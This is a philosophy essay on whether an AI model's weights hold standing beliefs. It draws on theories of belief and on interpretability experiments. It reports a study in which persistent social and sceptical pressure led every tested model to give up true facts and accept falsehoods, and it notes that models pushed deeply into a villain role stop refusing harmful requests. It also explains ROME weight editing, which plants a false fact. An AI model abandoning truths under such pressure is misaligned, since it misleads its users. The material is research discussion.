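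Someone who knows how to add can work out that 4,012 plus 5 is 4,017 without having met those numbers before, but no general rule leads from the name of a country to the name of its capital. The prompt does not contain the answer either, as it would if the model were describing a wall that someone had just shown it. The link between France and Paris must therefore have entered the weights during training, and in this respect the model's answer is more like a person's memory that 7 times 8 is 56. The model still has to compute something to produce the answer, but this is a weak objection to the comparison, because a sleeper's brain also has to do something to turn a memory into a judgement when somebody wakes her with a question.

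For many other questions, we can't tell from a model's answers whether it remembers them or works them out. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. At first the network memorized its training examples, so it got all of them right but did badly on new sums. Later it developed a general method, which amounts to adding angles around a circle, and then discarded what it had memorized. The network would have given the same correct answer to a sum from the training examples before and after this change, even though its weights first contained something like a record of that answer and later contained only a skill for working it out.

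Grammar raises the same difficulty. Given "I ate these", a model assigns "apples" a higher probability than "apple", and it treats other nouns the same way in many contexts. The weights persist and explain this pattern too, so by the reasoning of the fourth premise, the model should have a standing belief that "these" goes with plural nouns. A linguist may believe that, but a child who speaks correctly has probably never thought about it, and on Ryle's view the child's ability is not a belief.

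A defender of the argument can reply that one set of weights may hold both beliefs and skills, as a brain presumably does. This is a fair reply to the objection that weights hold no beliefs because they also hold grammar. But the fourth premise is still false as it stands, since the grammar persists and explains correct performance without being a belief. The premise needs to distinguish beliefs from skills. The obvious addition is that a belief has content that is true or false and that the system can use as a premise in reasoning about other things. The link between France and Paris seems to qualify, because a model can use it to work out which airport a traveller needs or what language the waiters will speak.

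### The weights and the rest of the system

The code for the forward pass, the rule for choosing tokens, and the machine that runs them persist along with the weights. Without the code, the weights are a long list of numbers with no content about France.

There is still a good reason to single out the weights, because they account for the difference between a system that gets the capital of France right and one that does not. The model still answers "Paris" if an engineer rewrites the code in another programming language so that it performs the same calculations, but it no longer gives that answer if the engineer keeps the code and loads the weights of an untrained network.

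However, a glass is also fragile because of its molecular structure, and the fragility still belongs to the glass rather than the structure. Similarly, the weights may be only the basis of a disposition that belongs to the whole running system. If a belief is a disposition, it would then belong to the system too.

Schwitzgebel, who identifies a belief with a pattern of dispositions, develops this thought into a view he calls superficialism, on which neural states and low-level architecture matter only because they support the pattern. He again compares belief to a personality trait. Something in an extravert's brain makes her sociable, but a creature with a completely different brain would be just as extraverted if it had the same sociable behaviour and feelings. If he is right, asking where in a language model the belief about Paris is makes no more sense than asking where in a person the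 extraversion is.

Schwitzgebel therefore does not need the last three premises. If a model's steady answers and inferences are close enough to the pattern, it believes* that Paris is the capital of France, whatever explains the pattern. He includes conscious experience in the pattern for ordinary belief, without the asterisk, so a system with no experience would be at best an in-between case. He still expects people to drop the asterisk in practice, because it is convenient to say that a robot "thinks" the pills are in the drawer where it left them.

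Other dispositional accounts leave out consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. The definition also doesn't specify where beliefs are located inside the believer. The paper surveys theories with increasingly strict requirements for a believer's internal structure and concludes that almost all of them allow language agents to have beliefs. So the case that language agents have beliefs doesn't depend on the claim that their weights hold those beliefs.

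Someone who wants to keep that claim can read "hold" in a weaker sense, in which the system has the belief because of its weights. I see no serious objection to this, but it no longer places the belief in the weights. The difference shows in a copy of the weights on a disk that isn't connected to anything. The disk holds the belief if the belief is in the weights, but holds only what a system would need to have it if the belief belongs to the running system. An idle server is like the sleeper, since a question is enough to get an answer from it, whereas the disk seems more like a book.

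### Information and truth

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) begin *Are Language Models Rational?* with a quick argument that language models have beliefs, which they consider too simple. According to the argument, many models can tell us the capital of France, so they seem to know it, and to know something is to believe it. But we can also learn things from a dictionary, or learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, and the dictionary and the snow only carry information without knowing anything.

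Many philosophers would say that a model differs from a dictionary because it represents the world and uses its representations. Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that models have representations, and ask what would make any of them a belief. They answer that beliefs have a standard of correctness, which is that they are supposed to be true. If someone falsely believes she is the head chef of a French restaurant, her belief is defective just because it is false, whereas nothing would be wrong with merely imagining it.

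Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models that have only been pretrained do not in general have beliefs, because their states do not meet this standard. Pretraining adjusts a model to predict text, so its internal states fulfil their function if they help it predict, even if they misrepresent the world. They argue that fine-tuning can change this when human raters reward truthful answers, because the model's states then acquire the further function of being true. Giving the model a camera, or training it on text that developers select for its truth, might have the same effect.

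This would make belief depend on a model's history. Suppose that fine-tuning for truthfulness leaves the weights that link France with Paris almost unchanged. The link could then count as a belief only after the fine-tuning, even though the model used it in nearly the same way before. Schwitzgebel would not accept this, since he thinks a believer's causal history matters only if it affects the believer's dispositions.

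Chalmers questions the claim about pretraining. Predicting text as well as possible may require generally true beliefs about the world, in which case pretraining rewards truth too, if imperfectly. Hofweber and colleagues reply that truth would then be only a means to prediction. But evolution presumably favoured true beliefs in our ancestors only as a means to survival and reproduction. Unless there is a relevant difference between the two cases, the argument against pretrained models would also show that our ancestors had no beliefs, which nobody concludes. Hofweber and colleagues also admit that human raters can reward only what they themselves take to be true, so the connection between fine-tuning and truth may be looser than their argument requires.

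### The endless list

Chalmers raises a problem for what he calls thought logging, a project that aims to list all of an AI system's attitudes over time. A system that believes that Paris is the capital of France seems also to believe that Paris is the capital of France or the moon is made of cheese. If believing p brings with it a dispositional belief in "p or q" for every sentence q, the list never ends. He suggests logging only active attitudes, or only the most significant ones, or searching for those that meet some criterion. These measures would shorten the log, but the system would still have infinitely many beliefs, and a finite set of weights cannot contain a separate record of each.

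Hofweber and colleagues' way of measuring a model's confidence also applies to an unlimited number of propositions. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways it might agree, such as "yes" or "indeed", to get as(p). The probabilities of all the ways it might disagree add up to ds(p). The model's credence, or degree of belief, is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

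If the model would agree with probability 0.90, disagree with probability 0.02 and otherwise avoid the question, its credence is 0.90/0.92, or about 0.98. The formula gives a credence for "p or q" as well as for p, and for the sum of 4,012 and 5 as well as for the capital of France. It is a useful measure of how the model would respond to a question, but a high credence does not show that the model had the belief before it was asked.

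One reply is that we should limit how much work it may take to activate a belief, much as philosophers limit a person's implicit beliefs to what she could quickly derive. Chalmers describes dispositional attitudes as typically inactive states that can become active, but he sets no such limit. Without one, a student who believes the axioms of geometry would believe every theorem that follows from them, including those that nobody has proved.

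A limit on computation is hard to apply to a language model, because the amount of computation in a forward pass hardly depends on the question. In each pass, an ordinary transformer performs the same multiplications for any two contexts of the same length, whether it is naming a capital or adding two numbers. We could instead count passes, and deny that a model already believes something if it needs a page of written reasoning to reach it. This would exclude the distant theorems but not the disjunction about cheese, which a capable model can judge at once.

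The kind of work a model does to reach a judgment seems to matter more than the amount. To judge that Paris is the capital of France or the moon is made of cheese, a model needs the link between France and Paris and an ability to handle the word "or", which it can use for every other disjunction. A finite set of weights can therefore produce endless correct answers from a limited number of facts and a few general skills. We can say that the weights hold the belief about Paris and that the model is merely ready to believe the disjunctions.

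This avoids the endless list of beliefs, but to apply it we would have to look inside the model and find out how it reaches its answers. Schwitzgebel regards questions about how many beliefs someone has stored as pseudo-puzzles that arise only for people who think of beliefs as stored items.

### Beliefs that evidence cannot change

In *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* (2020), Grace Helton argues that a mental state is a belief only if the person who has it can revise it in response to evidence. Her first premise is that anyone who believes something and has strong evidence against it, with nothing to outweigh that evidence, is rationally obliged to revise the belief. Her second is that people are obliged to revise a mental state only if they can, given the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have. Helton requires only the ability to revise, so stubborn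 people can still have beliefs. She intends the argument to cover dispositional beliefs as well as occurrent ones.

Helton's example of an unrevisable state is very close to a frozen weight. Sheryl has learned that her local farmer's market is on Fridays, but a small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this one view. She sees flyers announcing that the market has moved to Sundays, her friends repeatedly tell her so, and she comes across the market on a Sunday, but she keeps going every Friday. Helton concludes that Sheryl does not believe that the market is on Fridays. Helton grants that this sounds wrong at first, since Sheryl sincerely asserts that it is, acts on it and reasons from it. But people can also act on a long-running fantasy or reason from a supposition, so Helton doubts that these signs are enough for belief.

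Nothing a user types can change a frozen model's weights, so Helton's view seems to imply that such a model has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can learn from its context. It responds to corrections and often answers better after seeing a few examples. They conclude that a model's occurrent representations change in response to evidence and so could be beliefs. Its dispositional representations do not, so they suggest that Helton's argument could leave the model with occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones. The weights would then contain fixed representations that guide what the model does but are not subject to rational obligations.

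If that is right, our argument's conclusion is false even though the weights do explain the steady answers. A frozen model might still have a few standing beliefs, because Helton counts a view as trivially revisable if there could be no evidence against it, such as the view that nothing is both round and square. The model could then have a standing belief about round squares but none about Paris, which is rather odd.

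Under Helton's test, the fact that developers can train a model further does not make the model able to revise its weights. The test counts only existing mechanisms and skills, and a deployed model does not include the program that would train it, just as someone who could learn Mandarin cannot yet read it. A model that updates some of its weights while it reads does have such a mechanism, so by Helton's standard those weights could hold standing beliefs. The test also holds a person's present mechanisms fixed while allowing her other beliefs and feelings to change. To apply it to a model, we would already have to know whether the weights are mechanisms or mental states, which is what we were trying to find out.

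A better reply is that a frozen model does not behave like Sheryl. After reading that France has moved its capital to Lyon, the model can answer and reason accordingly for the rest of the conversation, whereas Sheryl's fixed view continues to govern what she says and does. Helton counts weakening or suspending a belief as revising it, and the news in the context arguably suspends the model's belief that Paris is the capital, even though the weights stay the same. This also fits Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*, which allow a model's dispositions to change when it receives new evidence.

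*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models weigh evidence in their context. It gave nine models the results of 64 coin tosses, either written out one by one or as a total, then added sixteen new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. The form of the evidence should make no difference. If 48 of the 64 tosses were heads, an ideal reasoner would put the probability of heads on the next toss at 0.74, and would lower it to 0.65 if only four of the new tosses were heads. A reasoner who treated the 64 tosses as if they were nine would drop to 0.44, and one who treated them as 151 would drop only to 0.70. The models treated the total as if it counted for anywhere from 9 to 151 tosses, and the written-out list as if it counted for 20 to 53. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

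But when the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, they gave the 64 tosses the weight of between 58 and 67 tosses in either form. This kind of revision probably satisfies Helton, since she asks only for an ability and these models can already reason in writing. However, the coin appears only in the prompt, so the experiment does not show how models weigh new evidence against something they learned in training.

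The revision also does not last. When the user starts a new conversation, the model again says the capital is Paris, although it has received no evidence that the news about Lyon was wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that people forget things too. But someone who forgets that the capital has moved does not usually return to complete confidence in the old one, so a closer comparison is a woman with severe amnesia who accepts the news every afternoon and wakes up every morning certain the capital is Paris. I think we would say that she believes it is Paris when she wakes up, and that she can revise the belief but cannot keep the revision. Helton does not say how long a revision must last.

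The amnesiac, though, is one person who hears the news once a day. A language model may be talking to thousands of people at once, only one of whom has mentioned Lyon. If each conversation has its own believer, the one told about Lyon has changed its mind permanently. If a single believer is behind all the conversations, it has both accepted the news and not accepted it at the same moment.

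## One set of weights, many conversations

Whether a frozen model has accepted the news about Lyon depends on what we count as the believer. A company can load one weight file onto many servers, each processing many conversations at once. Suppose one developer uses these weights in a homework helper told to answer accurately, and another uses them in a party game told to answer every question falsely. At the same moment, a student reads that Paris is the capital of France and a player reads that it is not. If the weights hold a standing belief about the capital, we have to say which answer expresses it.

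### An answer needs a context

Let q be the question "Is Paris the capital of France?" and suppose that a single set of weights θ gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Context c before the question | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 |
| An instruction to answer every question falsely | 0.03 |
| A news report that the capital has moved to Lyon | 0.10 |

The weights alone do not determine any of these probabilities. The function p_θ gives a distribution only for a particular context, and putting nothing before q is just one choice of context. A disposition to answer "yes" therefore belongs to θ together with c. By itself, θ has the more complicated disposition to make a system answer "yes" after the first context and "no" after the other two.

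To say what the weights believe, we need a rule that turns the whole column into one verdict. We could take an average,

Σ μ(c) · p_θ(yes | c ⊕ q), summed over the contexts c,

where μ(c) is the share we give to each context and the shares add up to 1. With equal shares the average is 0.37, so the weights would seem to believe that Paris is not the capital. If 98 percent of real conversations are like the first row and 1 percent are like each of the others, the average is 0.97. But then the belief depends on the customers. If everyone except the makers of the party game stopped using the file, the average would drop to 0.03 without a change in any weight.

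A better rule could count only contexts in which the model answers sincerely and has no special evidence about the question. That would exclude the second and third rows and leave 0.99. People can hide a belief and still hold it. Joe, who keeps quiet about the beer because speaking would set off a bomb, still believes that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who plays the party game still believes that Paris is the capital, and she even uses the belief, since she has to know the true answer to avoid giving it. However, it is difficult to tell sincere answers from pretence without assuming that we already know what the model believes.

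In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3, a Google model, yes-or-no questions with both possible answers. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations at the answer whether it was the factual one. In an empty context, the classifier also worked well on questions it had not seen. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers, the classifier's verdicts reversed too. The activations it relied on therefore seemed to track whether an answer was appropriate rather than true.

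The researchers next trained the classifier on examples with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to find something common to both. They tested it during longer conversations, including one about whether the model was conscious and another in which the model ended up describing itself as a god. The classifier's verdicts stayed roughly the same throughout on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation. The effect was much weaker when the context contained a science-fiction story clearly presented as a story. Such a classifier can therefore help distinguish some pretence from the model's usual answers, but its verdicts do not hold in every context.

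### A believer for each conversation

We can avoid the averaging problem by giving up the idea that the weights are the believer. Chalmers argues that the entities we talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. In a passage that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, he explains that a system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as expressing that belief. Interpretivist philosophers offer the same condition as a theory of belief itself. Chalmers uses it only to define "quasi-belief", so he can leave open whether a quasi-belief is a mental state at all. He says quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some about the size of the apartment.

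Chalmers denies that the model itself is the interlocutor. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarizes his reasons: a model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different contexts for one coherent description to fit. A particular machine is not a better candidate, because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and each machine also serves other users.

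He therefore identifies the interlocutor with a thread, a series of running instances of a model in which each later instance receives the conversational history of the one before it as context. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes his comparison to an Amazon shopping cart, which is a single cart to the customer even though it runs on hardware around the world. On this view, the interlocutor that has read about Lyon and the one that has not are different entities, so neither has contradictory quasi-beliefs.

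Congdon objects that an instruction to play a villain inverts a model's quasi-beliefs at once. He argues that anything a single prompt can invert is a prediction fitted to the context, not a psychological state. However, an actor's lines can also contradict the actor's beliefs, and an appropriate scheme of interpretation would treat them as acting. A model's behaviour sometimes gives a reason to interpret it the same way. Beckmann and Butlin cite a finding that a helpful assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refuses harmful requests, while a model pushed more deeply into the character does not. They also cite *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which found that convincing portrayals of historical figures left the model's internal representations of truth largely intact. Congdon's objection is stronger for the deeper cases, where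 nothing in the conversation still suggests pretence.

A thread can also pass from one model to another, for example when a chatbot's software sends an easy question to a fast model and a hard one to a model that reasons at length. Beckmann and Butlin think that such a switch replaces the mind. In their example, the model Claude is writing a rhyme that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before it starts the second line, it already has activations that represent "rabbit", and later tokens draw on them through attention. A new model cannot use the old model's keys and values, so it has to process the transcript from the beginning and may produce a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a believer lasts only as long as one model handles the conversation, which they call the virtual instance view.

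The switch matters even more for standing beliefs. The plan to write "rabbit" came from the conversation, whereas the link between France and Paris comes from the weights. If the second model has been fine-tuned to answer "Lyon", the thread's quasi-belief about the capital changes even though nobody has mentioned France. Chalmers can accept this, but it makes the thread an odd believer, since the switch preserves its memories of the conversation but replaces its general knowledge.

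The philosopher Simon Goldstein goes further than Chalmers and says that each conversation is an agent with real beliefs. In a comment on the Substack blog pauldfr, he explains objective interpretationism, the position he and Harvey Lederman defend. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the best explanation of its behaviour includes them, whether or not it has structured internal representations. He compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which he says are real if and only if the best geological theory includes them. He suspects that much of the puzzlement about role play comes from looking for one set of beliefs that fits the overall model.

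The blog's author replies that geologists posit plates as causes of what they observe, so a plate is more than a convenient way to organize the data. If beliefs are like plates, it should matter whether something inside the system causes the behavior we observe. Goldstein's standard also raises the question of how many believers there are. Millions of conversations would each contain an agent that believes Paris is the capital of France, and a single weight file would explain all of those beliefs. A simpler theory might attribute the belief once, to the model, and attribute to each conversation only what its user has added. But beliefs with a common explanation can still belong to different believers. If thirty pupils learned the capital from the same textbook, we would count thirty believers and would not add the textbook as another.

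The pupils each learned that Paris is the capital, whereas training set the model's weights before any conversation began. Each new agent would therefore start with the belief, and nobody would have it when no conversation was running. It could still be a standing belief, because the agent would keep it during an exchange about soup. But the functionalist definition with the states F₁ and F₂ makes learning that P the cause of the standing state, so it would have to allow for learning that took place before the believer existed.

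### The character as believer

Some users report that a distinct personality, which Chalmers calls "Aura", has emerged from long conversations with a chatbot. If such a user loses her account, starts again with the same model and brings back the same personality, she may feel that she has found Aura again. Neither Chalmers's view nor Goldstein's supports that feeling, because on both views the new conversation is a new entity.

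Beckmann and Butlin take characters of this kind seriously as possible minds. They define a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that can recur and that we can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. The helpful assistant is their clearest example. A model that imitates Charles Darwin on request is only playing a role, since the assistant's profile remains underneath. They describe two ways to count persona-minds. In the first, a mind lasts while a single persona is active in a single conversation. In the second, one mind spans all conversations in which a given model adopts the same persona.

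They also ran a small experiment on how a persona persists. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had gradually become Aura-like, then shifted the saved keys and values for its own past replies towards the assistant, without changing the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. The weights were identical, so the difference in persona came from activations saved from earlier in the conversation.

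The second way of counting would give the standing belief about Paris a single owner, the assistant, which is present wherever the model runs. It also brings back the problem about Lyon, because if one user credibly reports the move and another credibly reports that the plan has failed, the assistant believes both that the capital has moved and that it hasn't. Beckmann and Butlin answer that such a mind has many independent branches, and that contradictory beliefs in different branches are no stranger than a person having different beliefs at different times. This reply is coherent, but it means that each belief belongs to the assistant in a particular branch, which is a conversation. The view also requires personas with real boundaries between them. The main evidence Beckmann and Butlin cite for a structured space of personas comes from one study of 275 prompted roles in three models.

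### Predicting answers from one number

Instead of choosing a bearer in advance, we can ask how well beliefs attributed to the weights or to a conversation predict what a model will do. Besides the kidney patients, Smolin and Wilder tested models on transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly the werewolf, and on forecasts of social science experiments. Each setting had 500 cases. If z is the single degree of belief that they infer from a model's answers about a case, their assumption about a yes-or-no decision j, such as whether to order a test, is

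logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j · logit(z),

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) and β_j is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. With α_j = 0 and β_j = 2, for example, a degree of belief of 0.8 gives "yes" a probability of 0.94.

They estimated z from a model's answers to questions about probability and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, z explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers they had held back. Adding a second number did not detectably improve the predictions. The approach also worked when they fitted it on two settings and tested it on the third, or fitted it on some framings of a decision and tested it on another. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. One degree of belief per case therefore summarizes these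 models' behavior well, at least for questions with two possible states of the world.

To see how beliefs move within a conversation, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times from the same starting point. They then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. If one piece of reasoning leads to answers near 0.3 and another to answers near 0.6, the conversations have come to differ in what they support. The researchers measured this with the intraclass correlation,

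variance between pieces of reasoning / total variance for the case,

which is 0 if the choice of reasoning makes no difference and 1 if it fixes the answer completely. It was typically around 0.5. About half the variation among answers to the same case therefore came from which piece of reasoning the model had happened to produce.

Answers from one branch still helped predict decisions in another, though usually less well than answers from the same branch. Smolin and Wilder take this as a sign that instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs. But both branches had read the same patient's details or the same game, so the similarity does not come from the weights alone. We could separate the two influences by giving the same case to models with different weights and measuring how much less they agree.

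### Arguing a model out of a fact

Agreement between conversations is a different kind of stability from holding a position throughout one conversation. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested the latter on sixteen models, eight available by October 2025 and eight successors tested in February 2026. They tried to make each model accept, or at least suspend judgement on, five false claims: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5.

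The experimenters adapted their pressure to each model's replies. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model knows nothing because it only repeats its training data, used small concessions to demand larger ones, and criticized the way the model argued. Every model gave in to some form of pressure. The older models typically gave in within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough. Some newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted such appeals and gave in only after philosophical arguments about their right to be certain of anything.

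The study does not show how often models give in. The experimenters made five attempts per model and claim, stopped each one as soon as the model yielded, and counted a single success as enough. That shows none of the models is immune, but a model that yields once in five attempts gets the same result as one that yields every time. The experimenters also did not compare the models with people, some of whom might say they cannot really be sure the Earth is round if a sceptic pressed them for long enough.

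A standing belief can be open to revision, and on Helton's view it must be, so the reason a model changes its answer matters. The experimenters used social pressure and general scepticism but offered no evidence about Spain. A model that switches to Barcelona in response to an appeal to friendship therefore falls somewhat short of the stability that Schwitzgebel's belief* requires. The newer models' resistance to the same appeals counts in favour of attributing the belief to them. Philosophical doubt is a harder case, because a person who suspends judgement after reading Descartes may be responding to reasons, and she usually returns to her old beliefs afterwards.

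The models gave up facts that they had firmly defended at the start of the same conversation, but their weights did not change. The next user to ask for the capital of Spain can therefore expect to hear Madrid. Consistent answers across new conversations are good evidence that the weights supply something lasting, while consistency under pressure within a conversation shows how firmly a particular interlocutor holds it. Neither shows that the weights contain a record of the fact, because a model can be just as consistent about a sum that it works out afresh each time.

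## Can single beliefs be found inside the network

Researchers have looked inside the network to find out whether a model has a record of a fact. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that networks of a certain kind contain nothing that could be a single belief. They concluded that if human memory works like such a network, beliefs, like witches, do not exist. Philosophers call this position eliminativism. Ramsey and colleagues defended only the conditional claim and took no position on how human memory works.

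### Beliefs as separate causes

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires. Ramsey and colleagues treat it as a theory committed to what they call propositional modularity. This is the view that beliefs have contents that can be true or false, cause actions and other beliefs, and are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one without changing the others. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

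Discreteness also means that one belief can lead a person to a conclusion while another relevant belief plays no part. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough, but we ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which one he used, or whether he used both.

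Many older models of memory fit this picture. In a semantic network, each remembered proposition is a node linked to the concepts it involves, and a psychologist can delete one node without changing the rest. Ramsey and colleagues built a small neural network to show the contrast. Their Network A has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 68 connection weights and five biases, numbers that shift a unit's activation up or down. Each proposition is entered as sixteen binary digits, such as 11000011 00001111 for "Dogs have fur". They trained the network on ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It then correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in its training data.

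Every proposition about dogs uses the same sixteen weights, which are selected by the four 1s in the code for "dogs", and all propositions share the four weights that lead to the output. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular proposition caused an answer. They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". No identifiable part of Network B stores the added proposition, and the weights differ throughout the two networks. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because training runs that start from different random weights usually end with different weights even when the propositions are the same. The argument from shared weights does not depend on the comparison.

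Ramsey and colleagues also argue that different networks can store "Dogs have fur" without sharing any feature that a theory of networks could describe. In folk psychology, by contrast, we treat people who believe that dogs have fur as a group we can make general predictions about.

### Replies to the argument

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that a representation can be a cause without occupying a separate part of a network. Geneticists say that a gene causes sickle cell anaemia, although the gene's complex chemical structure probably has no special significance in biochemistry. Similarly, a belief could be a single cause in psychology even if its basis is scattered across a network. Egan also doubts that beliefs are as separable as the argument assumes, since someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something.

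The comparison with genes answers the objection that scattered things cannot be causes, but it does not help us identify which belief Clouseau used. Geneticists can tell the effects of one gene from those of another, but we would still need a way to separate Clouseau's belief about the hotel from his belief about the train if the same weights were behind both.

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed testing whether a belief had an effect by asking what would have happened without it. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich gives the example of someone who sees a car crash and dials 999. This person would not have called without the belief that there had been a crash, but would still have called without the belief that cats have fur. Stich objects that the test fails when another belief could have had the same effect. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion from his belief about the train and never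 thought of the hotel. Without the train belief, he might have remembered the hotel and drawn the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly indicate that the train belief had no effect. Experiments that delete part of a network and look for a change in behaviour face the same difficulty, because another part may take over.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offer a network as a counterexample to an assumption they think the original argument makes. The assumption is that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. The counterexample works only if the same features of the network are both shared among representations and separately active, which is hard to achieve even in a network built for the purpose.

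A belief might be the pattern of activation that a proposition produces. For "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units of Network A take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and other propositions produce other patterns. Ramsey and colleagues reply that such a pattern is too short-lived to be a standing belief. A disposition to produce the pattern would last, but they argue that in such a network one disposition cannot be causally active while another is inactive.

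Egan sees no need for a single account of standing and occurrent beliefs. A network's connection strengths and learning history may explain its standing beliefs, and its current activations may explain its occurrent ones. Chalmers later proposed the same division for language models. Others think that folk psychology never required separate internal parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* attributes replies of this kind to Daniel Dennett and John Heil, and Schwitzgebel's account does not require such parts either.

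Stich himself came to doubt that folk psychology being wrong about beliefs would mean there are no beliefs. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets existed. He could find no principled way to decide how wrong a theory must be before we should conclude that the things it describes don't exist, and he suspected that eliminativism has no definite truth conditions.

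One reply is that the dispute is an experimental question. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system can erase that sentence and leave the others intact. A neural network might likewise contain a hidden code that allows single beliefs to be picked out. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but in 1990 they saw no reason to expect one.

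### Feed-forward layers as memories

The feed-forward stages of a transformer are an obvious place to look. For a token whose list of activations is x, let kᵢ be the i-th row of a stage's first block of weights, vᵢ the i-th column of its second block, and f the fixed curve between them. Leaving out biases, the stage's output is

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ.

Each kᵢ works like a key. If it matches x well, f(kᵢ · x) is large, and the stage adds a large multiple of the value vᵢ to the activations. For example, a key might match when the activations carry both "France" and a request for a capital, and its value might raise the score of "Paris". A request for the language of France would match that key poorly, so the stage would add almost none of that value. GPT-2 has 3,072 of these pairs in each of its twelve layers.

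In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Geva and colleagues tested whether real keys behave this way. They sampled keys from a 16-layer model and collected the training passages that best matched each one. Human readers found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as a shared last word or topic. They found 3.6 patterns per key on average, so a typical key responds to more than one thing. Many keys also match to some degree at once, and the stage adds up all their values. So although the formula gives the weights the form of a memory, each fact does not have its own entry.

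### Tracing and editing a fact

In 2022, Meng and colleagues developed a method called causal tracing to find which activations matter for recalling a fact, and then a way to change the fact. These are early results, from GPT models released between 2019 and 2021. The tracing takes three runs:

1. The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris". The experimenters save all the activations.
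2. They run the prompt again but add random noise to the first activations for "The Eiffel Tower". The probability of "Paris" falls.
3. They repeat the noisy run and restore one saved activation, at one token and one layer. Its effect is the rise in the probability of "Paris" compared with the second run.

They repeat the third step for every token and layer. As Chalmers notes, restoring the last token's activations just before the output unsurprisingly has the largest effect. The more interesting peak is in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. For about a thousand facts in the largest version of GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the original answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the most effective activation at that token recovered 8.7 of those points.

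Deleting an activation can understate its contribution if a backup mechanism compensates. Restoring one avoids this problem because the noise has already disrupted the alternatives. However, the test shows only that the activation can bring the answer back. The model may have had other ways to produce it in the original run.

Meng and colleagues then edited the weights of a feed-forward stage in the middle layers with a method called ROME, short for rank-one model editing. Chalmers describes this as fine-tuning, but ROME does not retrain the network. It calculates a single change to one block. Let W be the second block of weights in the stage and h the list of numbers f(kᵢ · x) that the block receives, so that its output is Wh. At the last token of "The Eiffel Tower" the list is h*. The experimenters search for an output v* that would lead the rest of the model to say "Rome", and then replace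 W with

W′ = W + (v* − Wh*) uᵀ / (uᵀh*).

Multiplying W′ by h* gives exactly v*. The experimenters calculate the direction u from h* and the lists that ordinary text produces, so as to disturb the block's other outputs as little as possible. For any other list h, the output moves by

(v* − Wh*) · (uᵀh / uᵀh*).

If the last fraction is 0, nothing changes. If it is 0.1 for the Louvre, the Louvre gets a tenth of the same push towards Rome. So whether an edit can change only one fact depends on how much that fact's list overlaps with the lists for other facts, measured along u.

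After the edit, the model outputs statements that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and, as Chalmers reports, advice to fly there to see it. The edit is some evidence against Ramsey and colleagues, because it changes one fact in a network that stores many facts in the same weights. The record of that fact is still scattered, as Egan allowed. In the largest GPT-2, W contains about ten million weights, and a single edit may alter all of them.

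### What the edits miss

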